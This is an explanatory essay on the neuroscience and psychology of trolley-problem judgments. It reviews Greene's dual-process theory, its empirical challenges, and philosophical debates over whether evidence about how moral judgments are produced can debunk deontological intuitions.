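In 2001, Greene and his colleagues ran two fMRI experiments, each with nine undergraduates who read 60 dilemmas and judged whether a proposed act was "appropriate". The researchers classed a moral dilemma as "personal" if the act would probably cause serious bodily harm to particular people and did not merely redirect an existing threat. They classed taking one person's organs to save five as personal and keeping the money from a lost wallet as impersonal. Other dilemmas had no moral content, such as whether to travel by bus or train.

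Personal dilemmas produced more activity than the other kinds in three areas that earlier research had linked to emotion, including the medial frontal gyrus and the posterior cingulate gyrus. They produced less activity in parietal areas linked to working memory. In the first experiment they also produced less activity in part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes, but the second experiment did not replicate this. A check with five volunteers suggested that reading emotional words did not by itself explain the increase in medial frontal activity.

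These scans compared types of dilemma. The average for personal dilemmas included both volunteers who approved of pushing the stranger and those who refused, so the comparison could not link either answer to a brain process. The response times seemed to provide that link. In the second experiment, "appropriate" answers to personal dilemmas took 6.8 seconds on average and "inappropriate" ones took 5.0, with no significant difference for the other dilemmas.

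Greene, Nystrom and colleagues directly compared brain activity between different answers in *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004). They added 32 new volunteers to the nine from the second experiment. In one hard dilemma, townspeople are hiding from murderous soldiers, a baby is about to cry, and volunteers must judge whether it is appropriate to smother the baby to save everyone else. Hard personal dilemmas like this engaged the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex more than easy ones did. Frontal and parietal control regions were more active when volunteers gave consequentialist answers.

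The results did not all fit, because activity in the posterior cingulate, which the 2001 paper had counted as an emotional region, also predicted consequentialist answers. Greene replied that both kinds of judgment involve emotion, but that deontological judgments involve alarm-like feelings, while consequentialist ones involve currency-like feelings that people can weigh against each other. Berker objects that the only apparent support for this contrast is Greene's report of how the dilemmas feel to him.

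In a 2008 experiment, Greene and others tested causation by adding a distraction. Participants read personal dilemmas while digits scrolled beneath the text, and in the load condition they had to press a key whenever a 5 appeared. The extra task slowed consequentialist answers but not deontological ones, as the theory predicts. But it did not make consequentialist answers less common. The researchers suggested that participants had overcome the interference. Adina Roskies and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong replied that this makes sense only if participants already knew they wanted to reach a consequentialist answer.

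In 2007, Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on dilemmas adapted from Greene's. Such patients usually answer hypothetical questions normally, but when the harm was personal and the conflict severe, these six were more likely than the comparison groups to approve of sacrificing one person to save several. Berker notes that Koenigs and colleagues changed the wording to ask what participants *would* do, and people may admit that they would do something they consider wrong.

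Jorge Moll and Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza raised a more serious problem. The patients' damage extended into the anterior dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which the 2004 study had found to be more active for consequentialist answers. If that area supports consequentialist reasoning, damage to it should have made such answers rarer. Greene replied that the medial damage had weakened the patients' emotional response, so they had little to override, and that another part of the dorsolateral cortex was intact and could do the reasoning. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* finds no good evidence for this division of labour. Greene's reply is consistent with his theory, but he devised it to explain a result already known.

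May and colleagues report the same tendency toward consequentialist answers among psychopaths and people with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that can blunt emotion. But they also describe later evidence that the ventromedial cortex combines feelings with other considerations and is probably not the source of the feelings. If so, damage there may have disturbed how the patients weighed *c* against *e*, which would make them poor evidence about what happens when *e* alone is weak.

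### Slow answers and easy dilemmas

The 2001 response times were misleading. Greene's personal dilemmas included one in which a young architect could push his unpleasant boss off a building to get rid of him. Nearly everyone quickly answered "inappropriate", and such cases lowered the average time for that answer.

Suppose 20 people answer two dilemmas (the times are invented). In the architect case, 19 say "inappropriate" and one says "appropriate", and everyone takes three seconds. In the crying baby case, ten people give each answer, and everyone takes seven seconds. Within each dilemma, the two answers are equally fast. But if we pool the dilemmas, "inappropriate" averages 4.4 seconds and "appropriate" averages 6.6, because most of the "inappropriate" answers come from the faster dilemma and most of the "appropriate" answers come from the slower one.

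In 2009, McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the original data without the few dilemmas in which under 5% of participants had approved of the act, and the predicted pattern disappeared. Personal dilemmas still took longer than impersonal ones, but approving of the harm no longer took reliably longer than rejecting it. Greene and his colleagues had already conceded this in a footnote to their 2008 paper. Greene accepted most of McGuire's criticism and shifted the theory's focus from the difference between personal and impersonal dilemmas to the difference between deontological and consequentialist answers to difficult personal ones. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* treats this as an evasion. Narrowing a claim after a failed test is reasonable if researchers then test the narrower claim on new data. The 2008 load experiment was such a test, but its partial success has been hard to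 replicate.

Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon asked participants to remember a pattern of dots while they made moral judgments. This memory load made people less willing to kill one person to save five, but had no such effect when the sacrifice would save 500. The result fits the theory if 500 lives make the case for sacrifice obvious even to a distracted person. But critics argued that the same data suggest people can respond to numbers without much effort, because the number of lives affected their answers only under load or time pressure.

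*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016) reports much larger experiments. The 543 participants who had to answer quickly gave consequentialist answers in 48.6% of dilemmas, and the 559 who had to wait did so in 45.3%. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the one predicted. A cognitive load experiment with 311 people also found no significant effect, although a sample of that size could miss a modest one. In 2025, *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* still described the effect of load on answers to these dilemmas as debated, and cited several studies in which load did reduce consequentialist answers.

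Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested whether people reach consequentialist answers by correcting a deontological impulse. Their participants gave the first answer that came to mind, then thought about the dilemma and answered again. If the correction account were right, many participants should have switched from a deontological answer to a consequentialist one. According to the summary in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, only about 11% of the pairs of answers showed that switch. In about 74%, both answers were consequentialist, so 87.5% of the final consequentialist answers had been consequentialist from the start.

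This is strong evidence against the version of the theory in which slow reasoning corrects fast emotion. A defender could reply that comparing five with one is easy arithmetic, so controlled reasoning may take only a moment, and that people with a weak emotional response have nothing to correct. She could also point out that roughly twice as many people switched to a consequentialist answer as switched to a deontological one (about 5%, going by the rounded figures). But if a consequentialist answer can be fast or slow, we can't tell from response times which process produced it. Bago and De Neys concluded that many people have a consequentialist intuition too.

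### What a consequentialist answer measures

Greene's distinction between personal and impersonal harm did not last either. Frances Kamm imagined five people sitting on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. You can save them by turning it, but it will then crush a bystander. Kamm thinks turning it is permissible, although the harm is personal by Greene's criteria. Greene later admitted the criteria do not work.

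Many of the original dilemmas also fail to set duties against outcomes. Killing an unpleasant boss is a poor way to maximize welfare, so a consequentialist would refuse too. Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five professional philosophers to classify Greene's dilemmas. By Berker's count, most of the five saw a conflict between a deontological and a consequentialist option in only five of 19 personal dilemmas. (*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* gives 48% for a related set.)

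In 2012, Kahane and colleagues separated whether a moral answer is intuitive, meaning immediately compelling to most people, from whether it is consequentialist. The trolley cases combine the two. In the footbridge case, the intuitive answer is deontological. But when a small lie would spare someone great distress, most people find it obvious that you may tell it, which is the consequentialist answer. Someone who holds that lying is always wrong has to resist that intuition. They scanned people who were judging dilemmas of both kinds. Counterintuitive answers were harder and engaged part of the anterior cingulate cortex more, whether they were deontological or consequentialist. Most of the differences in brain activity depended on whether the answer was intuitive.

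Greene and two colleagues disputed in 2014 whether the deontological answers in Kahane's cases were counterintuitive. Even if Kahane was right, a version of dual-process theory still holds, in which people need more control to go against an intuition than to follow it. But that version doesn't link control to deontological or utilitarian judgments in particular.

Kahane and colleagues argued in 2015 that many people who would push the stranger care little about the greater good and are simply less troubled by harming someone. Paul Conway and colleagues replied in 2018 that concern for the greater good does appear when researchers separate it from indifference to harm. They used a method called process dissociation. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* (Christov-Moore, Conway and Iacoboni, 2017) explains it in detail. Each dilemma has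 two versions. Smothering the baby saves the townspeople's lives in one version but only saves them from forced labour in the other, where both duties and outcomes count against it.

Let *p* be the proportion of dilemmas in which a person rejects the harm when it would produce the better outcome, and *q* the proportion when it would not. The method assumes that she follows outcomes with probability *U*. If she does not, she rejects the harm as such with probability *D*, and otherwise accepts it. This gives

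*q* = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D* and *p* = (1 − *U*) × *D*,

so *U* = *q* − *p* and *D* = *p* / (1 − *U*).

Suppose Ann and Ben each accept half of the sacrifices that would save lives, but Ann rejects 90% of the pointless harms and Ben rejects only 60%. An ordinary trolley study would give them the same score. Process dissociation gives Ann a *U* of 0.4 and a *D* of 0.83, and Ben a *U* of 0.1 and a *D* of 0.56. Ben's low *U* means that concern about outcomes explains little of his willingness to sacrifice people.

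Pooled results suggest that the two scores are mostly uncorrelated across people. Earlier work had linked *D* to empathic concern and *U* to enjoyment of effortful thinking, and found that cognitive load reduced only *U*. Christov-Moore and colleagues scanned 19 adults who watched videos of needles piercing a hand, and tested them on the dilemmas at least a month later. Stronger activity in the posterior inferior frontal cortex during the painful videos predicted a higher *D* but not a higher *U*. Because the volunteers were not thinking about dilemmas in the scanner, the activity can't be a by-product of making the judgment. But 19 people is a small sample for such a correlation, and activity in the region may reflect how vividly people imagine physical sensations.

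*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* objects that even process dissociation assumes part of what it is meant to test. The method allows for only these two moral tendencies, and it assumes that anyone following outcomes always picks the better one. A person who tries to minimize deaths but makes a mistake would look like someone following a rule. The objection is fair, but it matters more for some studies than others. Random misclassification usually hides a difference between groups. Mistakes would create a false difference only if they varied with whatever the researchers are comparing, which might well happen under cognitive load, when people make more mistakes.

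The same critique describes an experiment with live mice. Participants had 20 seconds to press a button that would redirect a painful but non-lethal shock from five mice to one. 16% let the five take the shock, while 34% of those who only read about the choice said they would. People's answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did with the mice, so a theory of how people answer trolley questions may explain little about how they act.

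### Trolleys in 45 countries

Greene's group replaced the distinction between personal and impersonal harm with the narrower idea of personal force, which means harming someone with the strength of your own muscles. Pushing the stranger involves personal force, but dropping him through a trapdoor by hitting a switch does not. In 2009 the group reported that Americans judged a sacrifice more harshly when it involved personal force, especially when the agent used the victim as a means.

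In 2022, Bago and a large international team published a replication with about 27,500 participants in 45 countries. People in Western, Eastern and Southern countries judged a sacrifice more harshly when it involved personal force. The extra effect of combining personal force with using someone as a means replicated in Western countries. Elsewhere the evidence was inconclusive and depended on which participants the researchers excluded.

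This establishes the basic contrast between the dilemmas beyond reasonable doubt and makes it less likely that the effect is limited to American students, who took part in much of the early work. But the participants answered questionnaires, and several theories predict the same answers, including one that traces the effect to a learned dislike of pushing people and one that contrasts emotion with reasoning.

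### Values learned from experience

Dual-process theory, as Greene first presented it, left open where the emotional response to pushing comes from. In 2013, Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett each proposed an answer based on research into how people and animals learn from reward. That research distinguishes two ways of choosing an action. In model-based choice, you work out what each available action would lead to and pick the one with the best expected result. In model-free choice, you rely on a stored value for the action itself, which reflects how it has turned out before. After each experience, the stored value moves part of the way towards the latest result:

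new value = old value + α × (result − old value),

where α, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a child begins with a value of 0 for shoving people, every shove brings tears and a scolding worth −10, and α is 0.2. The value falls to −2, then −3.6, then about −4.9, and gets closer to −10 with each further shove.

In the footbridge case, the stored value of pushing someone is strongly negative. The five people on the track do not change that value, because they played no part in the experiences that created it. Hitting a switch has led to good, bad and trivial results in the past, so its stored value is close to zero and model-based reasoning can determine the judgment.

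Cushman and Crockett thus explain the difference between the dilemmas without opposing emotion to reason. Both ways of choosing rely on values, which are attached to actions in model-free choice and to expected outcomes in model-based choice. This could help explain why Greene's team found activity in a supposedly emotional region when people gave consequentialist answers. Cushman also uses the idea to explain why people often condemn harmful acts more than equally harmful omissions. Model-free learning attaches values to actions, and not acting is seldom a distinct action.

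Crockett adds Pavlovian responses, which are reflexes such as recoiling from signs of pain. Such a reflex might make someone stop thinking through a plan when she imagines its horrible first step, before she considers the five lives it would save. Serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, may influence these reflexes. In an experiment that May and colleagues cite, people gave fewer consequentialist answers after a drug raised their serotonin.

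If this account is right, a moral intuition can carry information about past outcomes even when the person cannot remember them. With α at 0.2, the latest result contributes 20% to the stored value, the one before it 16% and the one before that 12.8%. The aversion to shoving then summarizes what shoving has usually led to. But a learned aversion can be out of date, as other stored values can. After long training, a rat may keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, because the stored value of pressing hasn't changed. People may also learn from results that have little to do with harm. A child whose teachers punish her for writing with her left hand could acquire an aversion to it in the same way.

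The evidence for this account is still indirect. In 2012, Cushman and colleagues had volunteers carry out pretend violence, such as hitting a false leg with a hammer. The volunteers knew that nobody would be hurt, but their blood vessels constricted more than when they watched someone else do it or made similar harmless movements. This is consistent with an aversion to the action itself, but it does not show that the volunteers learned that aversion from experience. Few of them are likely to have hit anyone's leg with a hammer, so they must have generalized from milder acts, learned from other people or been born with some of the aversion.

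Greene and Young (2020) describe learning deficits in psychopaths that affect their judgments as well as their behaviour. Some psychopaths do not distinguish a rule against hitting from a rule against talking out of turn, even though a teacher could legitimately abolish only the second. This would make sense if people normally learn the difference partly from the distress that hitting causes. But psychopaths are also unusually impulsive, so they are an imperfect test of any theory about learning.

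### What survives of the theory

Recent brain studies do not support a neat division between regions for emotion and regions for moral reasoning. Fu and colleagues pooled 22 articles on moral dilemmas and found no consistent activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. They found that area only when they looked for regions that tend to be active alongside those engaged more by dilemmas than by other moral tasks. Their main analysis does not refute Greene, because it mostly compared dilemmas with control tasks and did not separate consequentialist from deontological answers.

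Activity in the brain regions that Greene's team linked to emotion in 2001 may instead reflect how vividly people picture a dilemma, and the footbridge may be easier to picture than the switch. These regions overlap with what neuroscientists now call the default mode network, which is often active when people remember or imagine things. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* cites evidence that the network's activity during a memory task depended on how much detail people held in mind, not on emotional tone.

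Some of dual-process theory's predictions remain too loose to test well. Earlier studies found that chronic stress makes people choose deontological answers more often, which would fit the theory if stress weakens control. In 2025, *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found* reported no such effect in either a reanalysis of earlier data or a preregistered replication. The paper suggests that people adapt to long-lasting stress and keep the two processes in balance. If the theory is compatible with both an effect and no effect, neither result is evidence for it.

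Researchers are also starting to measure separately how far people rely on rules, cost–benefit reasoning, intuition and deliberation, which earlier work often combined. *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2026) presents questionnaire measures of each. Separate measures are useful because someone can apply a rule after long thought or see at a glance that five deaths are worse than one. In *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, Greene now attributes moral judgment to general-purpose brain systems that people also use to represent value, control their thoughts, imagine distant events and understand other minds.

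The evidence still supports the more modest psychological claim that aversion to harming someone and concern about outcomes both influence answers to these dilemmas, and that they vary partly independently from person to person. Either can act quickly. If Maria said that you may push the stranger, an observer could not tell from her answer or her response time whether she cared a great deal about the five or very little about the one.

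## Can knowing how a judgment was produced show that it is wrong?

Suppose the hospital's ethics committee learns that Maria disliked her physiotherapist because he looked like a former landlord, and that she would have condemned him even if the session had been gentle. The committee can then learn nothing from her verdict about what he did. He may still have acted wrongly, but the committee needs another reason to think so. This is a debunking argument, an argument that a belief loses its support because of what caused it.

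Knowing how a judgment was produced can cancel its value as evidence, but hardly ever shows that the judgment is false. Bayes' theorem shows why. In the earlier example, Maria's verdict raised a committee member's confidence that the physiotherapist acted wrongly from 0.65 to about 0.74, because patients like her condemned 90% of wrong acts but only 60% of permissible ones. Someone who debunks the verdict shows that these percentages are closer together than the committee member supposed. If both are 75%, her confidence returns to 0.65. It would fall below 0.65 only if patients were more likely to condemn permissible acts than wrong ones, and people who debunk judgments rarely try to show that.

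Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer have made the best-known attempts to debunk moral judgments using brain research. Both argue that dual-process theory gives people reason to distrust deontological intuitions but not consequentialist judgments.

### Singer's argument from evolution

Moral philosophers often test a theory by comparing what it implies with people's intuitions about particular cases. Consequentialism seems to imply that you should push the stranger off the footbridge. Most people think you should not, and many philosophers count this against the theory. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, asks why such intuitions should count for anything if they are a residue of evolution. Applied to the trolley cases, his argument runs roughly as follows:

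1. For most of our evolutionary history, people lived in small groups and could attack one another only at close quarters, by hitting, pushing or strangling, or with a stick or stone. (Empirical)
2. They evolved immediate emotional responses to such violence, and these responses explain why most people condemn pushing the stranger but accept hitting the switch. (Empirical)
3. It makes no moral difference whether someone kills by a method that is a million years old or by one that is two hundred years old. (Normative)
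4. If only a morally irrelevant difference between two cases explains why our intuitions about them differ, we should give that difference in intuition no weight. (Normative)
5. So we should give no weight to the intuition that pushing the stranger is wrong although hitting the switch is not. (Conclusion)

The second premise is doubtful. Greene used to give a similar evolutionary explanation, but he now thinks that people mostly learn their aversion to pushing during their own lives, through general-purpose brain systems (*The rat-a-gorical imperative*, 2017). He doesn't think this makes the intuition trustworthy, because learning can mislead people as easily as inheritance can.

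Singer's argument depends mostly on premise 3. Without it, he would have to argue that the intuition is untrustworthy simply because it evolved. Berker objects that consequentialist intuitions presumably owe as much to evolution, as does the human capacity for mathematics and science. Singer replies that the consequentialist response does not seem to come from our evolutionary past. He wants to separate moral judgments that have an evolutionary or cultural basis from those that have a rational one. But Berker points out that a judgment can have both. The judgment that five is more than one has a rational basis, even though our ability to compare small numbers presumably evolved.

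Richard Joyce and Sharon Street have developed more careful evolutionary arguments. They start from the idea that moral beliefs could have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce whether or not the beliefs were true. The belief that parents must look after their children, for example, would probably have spread even if there were no moral facts. Joyce concludes that all moral judgments are unjustified, and Street that all value judgments would be unjustified if certain realist views of value were correct. Neither conclusion helps Singer, since both count against consequentialist judgments too. To single out deontological intuitions, he would have to show that evolution favoured true beliefs about overall welfare but not true beliefs about duties, and Berker sees no clear way to do that.

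### Greene's direct route

Greene (2014), in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, describes two ways in which cognitive science can bear on ethics. He calls one the direct route. In general terms, it goes like this:

1. People's judgments about some matter respond to a certain factor. (Empirical)
2. That factor is morally irrelevant. (Normative)
3. We ought to put less trust in judgments that respond to a morally irrelevant factor. (Normative)
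4. So we ought to put less trust in these judgments. (Conclusion)

Greene's simplest example is research finding that a defendant's race influences juries' decisions in death penalty cases. Nearly everyone agrees that it shouldn't, so at least some of those decisions are unfair. The finding shows people who already oppose racial bias where some of it occurs, but it doesn't challenge anyone's values.

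Greene therefore adds a case about incest. Joe and Jane are siblings who grew up apart and fell in love after meeting as adults. They take precautions against having children, but many people still condemn them. Greene supposes that science shows this reaction comes from an emotional response that evolved to prevent genetic disease in offspring. He says that if birth defects are not a special risk for this couple and we have no other reason to condemn them, we should not do so.

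The evidence about incest is weaker than the evidence about juries. Researchers can find out what influences juries now by comparing sentences in similar cases with defendants of different races. The claim about incest concerns our remote ancestors, and at most it shows that people fail to respond to the relevant fact that the usual danger is absent.

Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science*, argues that the evolutionary story has no real bearing on whether we are right to condemn all incest. If we can find a good reason to condemn all incest (perhaps it erodes boundaries that families need), that reason holds wherever our inclination to condemn it came from. If we can't, we should probably stop condemning all incest, and we could have discovered this without any science. The science might prompt someone to ask the question, but meeting Joe and Jane might do the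 same.

Lott's objection works only if an intuition isn't evidence until someone finds a reason for it. People seldom treat intuitions that way. An experienced nurse may sense that a doctor put unfair pressure on a patient before she can say what was unfair about it, and her colleagues would be foolish to ignore her. If an unexplained intuition can be evidence, its origin affects how good that evidence is. The biology of incest avoidance would then matter when someone condemns Joe and Jane but can't say why, though not when they have an independent argument.

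People who can't give a reason for their judgment may still be responding to one. The philosopher Peter Railton discusses a similar story in which a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, sleep together once, use several kinds of contraception and come to no harm. According to Greene's summary, Railton thinks they played Russian roulette with their relationship. If people sense this when they recoil from the story, they are responding to a real risk other than birth defects.

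### Berker's dilemma

Berker published his criticism in 2009, before Greene divided his case into two routes. He argued that the brain research contributes nothing to the conclusion that people should distrust deontological intuitions.

Even if deontological intuitions come from emotion and consequentialist ones from reasoning, we would need a reason to think emotion is the worse guide before trusting only the consequentialist ones. A long philosophical tradition holds that emotions help people notice what matters morally. Greene's own scans also linked consequentialist answers to a brain region he had counted as emotional.

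Another argument treats deontological intuitions as heuristics, the mental shortcuts that often mislead people about probability. Psychologists know those shortcuts mislead people because they can compare people's answers with the correct ones, but there is no agreed set of right answers to moral dilemmas. Some shortcuts are also perfectly reliable. For example, you can tell whether a number is divisible by three by checking whether the sum of its digits is divisible by three.

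Berker thinks Greene and Singer do better when they argue that deontological intuitions respond to how "up close and personal" a harm is, and that this is morally irrelevant. Greene accepts this as a fair statement of his view, with small changes of wording. But the argument depends only on which features of a case people respond to and whether those features matter morally. It would be just as good if the intuitions had nothing to do with emotion, or if a single process produced both deontological and consequentialist judgments.

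This leaves Greene and Singer with a dilemma. If they infer from the kind of brain process behind a judgment that the judgment is unreliable, the inference is bad. If they appeal instead to a view about which factors matter morally, they reach that view by reflection, not experiment, and their argument doesn't depend on the neuroscience.

Greene replied in *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker* (Greene, 2010), which he circulated as work in progress. He agrees that no moral conclusion follows from scientific findings alone, but he denies that this makes the findings irrelevant. The conclusion about unfair juries depends on both a moral premise about race and the discovery that race affects what juries decide, which nobody could establish by reflection alone.

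Greene is right about this, but it doesn't answer Berker's main complaint, which was about neuroscience. Greene largely concedes that complaint. He says that dual-process theory is a psychological theory and that brain data are one of several kinds of evidence for it. He and Berker agree that his argument needs a moral premise and doesn't need brain data. They still disagree about whether the psychology favours one moral theory over another.

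Greene also resists the other half of the dilemma. He accepts that an emotional or evolved process may be reliable, but thinks such processes are more likely to respond to irrelevant factors in some circumstances. This kind of reasoning is sound in principle. If the committee learned that a member was drunk when she voted, the others would trust her vote less, even if they couldn't find a flaw in her argument. They know from experience that drunk people make mistakes on questions where anyone can check the answer. To treat emotion in moral judgment like drunkenness, Greene would need a similar record of mistakes, and people would have to agree about which judgments were mistaken.

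Berker considers what he calls the best case for neuroscience, in which a part of the brain that becomes active whenever people make some blatant error of logic also becomes active whenever they have a certain moral intuition. If nobody could find a connection between the error and the intuition, Berker would keep trusting the intuition and wait for finer measurements. He asks whether you would start killing babies because the intuition against infanticide shared a brain region with a logical fallacy. If someone did find the same confusion in both, that discovery would discredit the intuition, and the scan would only have suggested where to look. He compares the scan to a mathematician's tip to try a certain theorem, since your justification for the result would be the proof you then found, not the tip.

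The infanticide example is persuasive partly because that intuition has so much other support. For an intuition about a strange case without such support, a strong and well-tested link between the underlying brain activity and error might reasonably lower someone's confidence, even before anyone had found the confusion. But that link would have to be far more specific than the associations between brain regions and mental processes that researchers have found so far.

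### Pushing a man and dropping him

In 2009, Greene's group asked separate groups of people about four versions of the footbridge dilemma. Greene reports the results in his notes.

| How the agent kills the stranger to save five | Said it was morally acceptable |
|---|---|
| Pushes him with bare hands | 31% |
| Pushes him with a pole | 33% |
| Drops him through a trapdoor, with a switch next to him | 59% |
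| Drops him through a trapdoor, with a switch away from the footbridge | 63% |

Using the pole removes bodily contact, and moving the switch adds distance, but neither change made a statistically significant difference. The large gap is between the pole and the nearby switch, where the main change is that the agent no longer uses personal force, meaning his own muscular strength. In every version, the agent uses the stranger's body to stop the trolley, and the stranger's death saves five people. The number of lives and the use of a person as a means therefore can't explain the gap.

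Berker suspected that some participants had not accepted the story as told. Those who doubted that killing the stranger would save the five were more likely to condemn it. Greene replies that his group measured these doubts and adjusted for them, which reduced the difference between the standard switch and footbridge cases by only about 10%. This result and the later replication in 45 countries make it very likely that personal force, or something close to it, affects people's judgments.

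It is less clear how close. Berker asks how people would judge someone who made the stranger step off the bridge by holding him at knifepoint, threatening his family or tricking him into stepping backwards. Greene says that these examples would not refute his claim, but people's answers could still change how it should be interpreted. If they condemned a threat as harshly as a push, they might be responding to the way the agent overpowers someone, which is much more plausible as a morally relevant factor than muscular strength.

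Even if the factor is muscular strength, the 26-point gap between the pole and the trapdoor only describes the people who answered. It doesn't show whether anyone may kill the stranger. Greene adds the normative premise that personal force is irrelevant to whether an act like this is acceptable. No experiment supports that premise, and it hardly seems to need one. Berker himself says that no reasonable philosopher would think it matters morally whether someone does harm with bare hands or from a distance. Greene concludes that a morally irrelevant factor strongly influences people's judgments about trolley problems, and that those judgments are therefore at least somewhat unreliable.

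This is a moral conclusion, and neither premise supports it alone. But it doesn't show that pushing the stranger is acceptable. Sixty-seven per cent of people did not accept killing him with the pole, and 41% did not accept using the nearby trapdoor. If everyone who accepts the pole would also accept the trapdoor, personal force accounts for the difference of 26 percentage points, or about two-fifths of the opposition to the pole. The other three-fifths comes from people who would object to either method, and the argument gives them no reason to change their minds.

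If force is irrelevant, people who condemn using the pole but accept using the trapdoor are inconsistent. They could resolve this by accepting both acts or by condemning both. One person might realize that her horror at pushing was only about the physical struggle, and accept both. Another might realize that the switch had hidden from her what she was doing to the stranger, and condemn both. Neither the experiment nor the premise that force is irrelevant shows which correction is better.

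Greene's group got these results from questionnaires, so behavioural data were enough. If the researchers had also scanned the participants, the moral relevance of personal force would have been the same whether they found two distinct patterns of activity or no difference. Greene says in his notes that neuroscience has played no role in the argument up to this point. Brain data might have helped the researchers guess which factor to test. Berker gives the example of a brain region that distinguishes intended from unintended actions in tasks unrelated to morality. If it became active during certain dilemmas, researchers might test whether intention explains people's answers, and after that test they would no longer need the scan.

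### The camera and the unfamiliar problem

Greene uses the indirect route to try to show that the fault lies with deontological intuitions in particular. He compares the brain to a camera that has automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings, such as those for portraits or landscapes, are quick and work well in the situations the manufacturer planned for. Manual mode is slower, but the photographer can adjust it to any situation.

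People have automatic settings too, on Greene's account. If you saw children set fire to a stray dog, you would know at once that it was wrong. If a vegetarian friend then argued that eating pork from a factory farm is just as bad, you would have to look for differences and decide whether they matter, which is manual mode. Unlike a camera's, our automatic settings never switch off, but we can overrule them. The argument then goes as follows:

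1. Automatic emotional responses mainly support deontological judgments, and conscious reasoning mainly supports consequentialist ones. (Empirical)
2. Automatic responses work well only when trial and error has shaped them, through genes, culture or a person's own experience. (Empirical)
3. When we face an unfamiliar moral problem, we ought to rely less on automatic responses and more on conscious reasoning. (Normative)
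4. Many important moral problems are unfamiliar, meaning that our evolutionary, cultural and personal experience of them is inadequate. (Empirical, except that someone has to decide what counts as adequate)
5. So when we face these problems, we ought to trust consequentialist judgments more than deontological ones. (Conclusion)

Greene summarizes the thought behind premise 3 by saying that good instincts about unfamiliar moral problems would be "a cognitive miracle".

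Bruni, Mameli and Rini (2014), in *The science of morality and its normative implications*, ask whether the normative claims in such arguments are themselves moral. The two routes differ on this point. "Personal force is irrelevant" is a moral claim, which a consequentialist and a deontologist could in principle dispute on moral grounds. Premise 3 is a claim about how to form beliefs, like the advice not to trust your sense of direction in a strange city, and both sides could accept it without giving up any of their moral views. The great attraction of the indirect route is that it seems to escape Berker's dilemma, because the premise that links the psychology to the conclusion is normative, but nobody needs a moral theory to accept it.

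*Greene contra Ethics (Railgun Remix)*, a set of lecture notes, loosely reconstructs one strand of Greene's article and reaches an even broader conclusion. If the argument succeeds, nobody may use a judgment about a particular case as a premise in ethics unless they have inferred it from something else. That would apply to every moral theory, including consequentialism, since consequentialists also use examples.

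Premise 4 is the weakest. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, asks how much experience makes a problem familiar. Greene gives driving a car for the first time as an example of an unfamiliar task. But a learner already knows how to judge distances, follow moving objects and coordinate her hands and eyes, and she may have spent years as a passenger. Greene also says that people can acquire a fear of guns from their culture without ever having been harmed by one. Cars, like guns, are a recent invention, so culture may have prepared people for driving too. Dale argues that no problem is unfamiliar if any relevant experience counts, while almost every problem is unfamiliar if only an exact match counts, because circumstances never repeat exactly. He concludes that philosophers should abandon the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar problems.

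That goes too far, because many useful distinctions come in degrees. No exact number of operations makes a surgeon experienced, but patients are right to prefer one who has done hundreds. Greene could say that the less relevant experience people have, the less they should trust their automatic responses. The footbridge would still be a mixed case, because most people know a lot about shoving and about what death means to a family, but almost nothing about situations in which shoving somebody saves five lives.

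The word "inadequate" causes a deeper difficulty. Experience is adequate if it has given people reliable responses, so we can't tell whether a problem is unfamiliar in Greene's sense until we know whether our responses to it are reliable, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. Greene offers two rough signs of an unfamiliar problem. Either it arises from recent cultural developments, as climate change does, or people agree on the non-moral facts but disagree about what to do. But careful reasoners disagree too, and disagreement shows at most that somebody is mistaken, not that the people who relied on intuition are.

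In 2017, Greene gave a more precise account, in which good intuitions require good data and a good trainer. Good data means a representative set of cases to learn from, and a good trainer means feedback that matches the values we hold. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but badly on a frozen lake in Manitoba. If her instructor praises her for catching the wrong fish, more practice will not help. This account improves on the vague idea of familiarity because researchers could try to compare the cases people learned from with the case in front of them.

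Greene argues that our aversion to pushing people is unreliable in the footbridge dilemma. In ordinary life, pushing people hurts them and saves nobody. In the dilemma, pushing the stranger saves more people than it kills, but the aversion remains. He says such intuitions give "the right answers to the wrong questions". If the aversion is only a stored summary of how pushing usually turns out, it is useless once the outcome is given. But a deontologist thinks the stranger has a claim not to be used in this way, whatever the outcome. Greene's account may explain how she came to believe this, but it shows that she is asking the wrong question only if the right question is about consequences.

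### Are consequentialist judgments any safer?

Greene needs premise 1 to protect consequentialist judgments from his own argument. In his notes, he supports it with evidence that consequentialist judgments are not intuitive in the psychologist's sense. People who approve of hitting the switch always know why, but people often distinguish between harming someone as a means and as a side effect without being able to say so. Greene and Joseph Paxton also found that people gave more consequentialist answers after working on tricky math problems that made them distrust their first thoughts. In a brain-scanning study that was unpublished at the time, Greene's group found that disapproval of pushing the stranger went with more medial prefrontal activity, while disapproval of turning a trolley away from one person and onto five went with more dorsolateral activity, which Greene associates with reasoning.

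The scanning result would be useful if it held up, because it compares two refusals that feel equally obvious. But the general claim is hard to reconcile with Bago and De Neys's finding that most people who end with a consequentialist answer started with one. Greene also appeals to patients with damage to emotional brain regions, but Berker notes that many such patients make disastrous decisions in their own lives. Their consequentialist answers may show what happens when emotion is weak, but they are weak evidence that people judge better without it.

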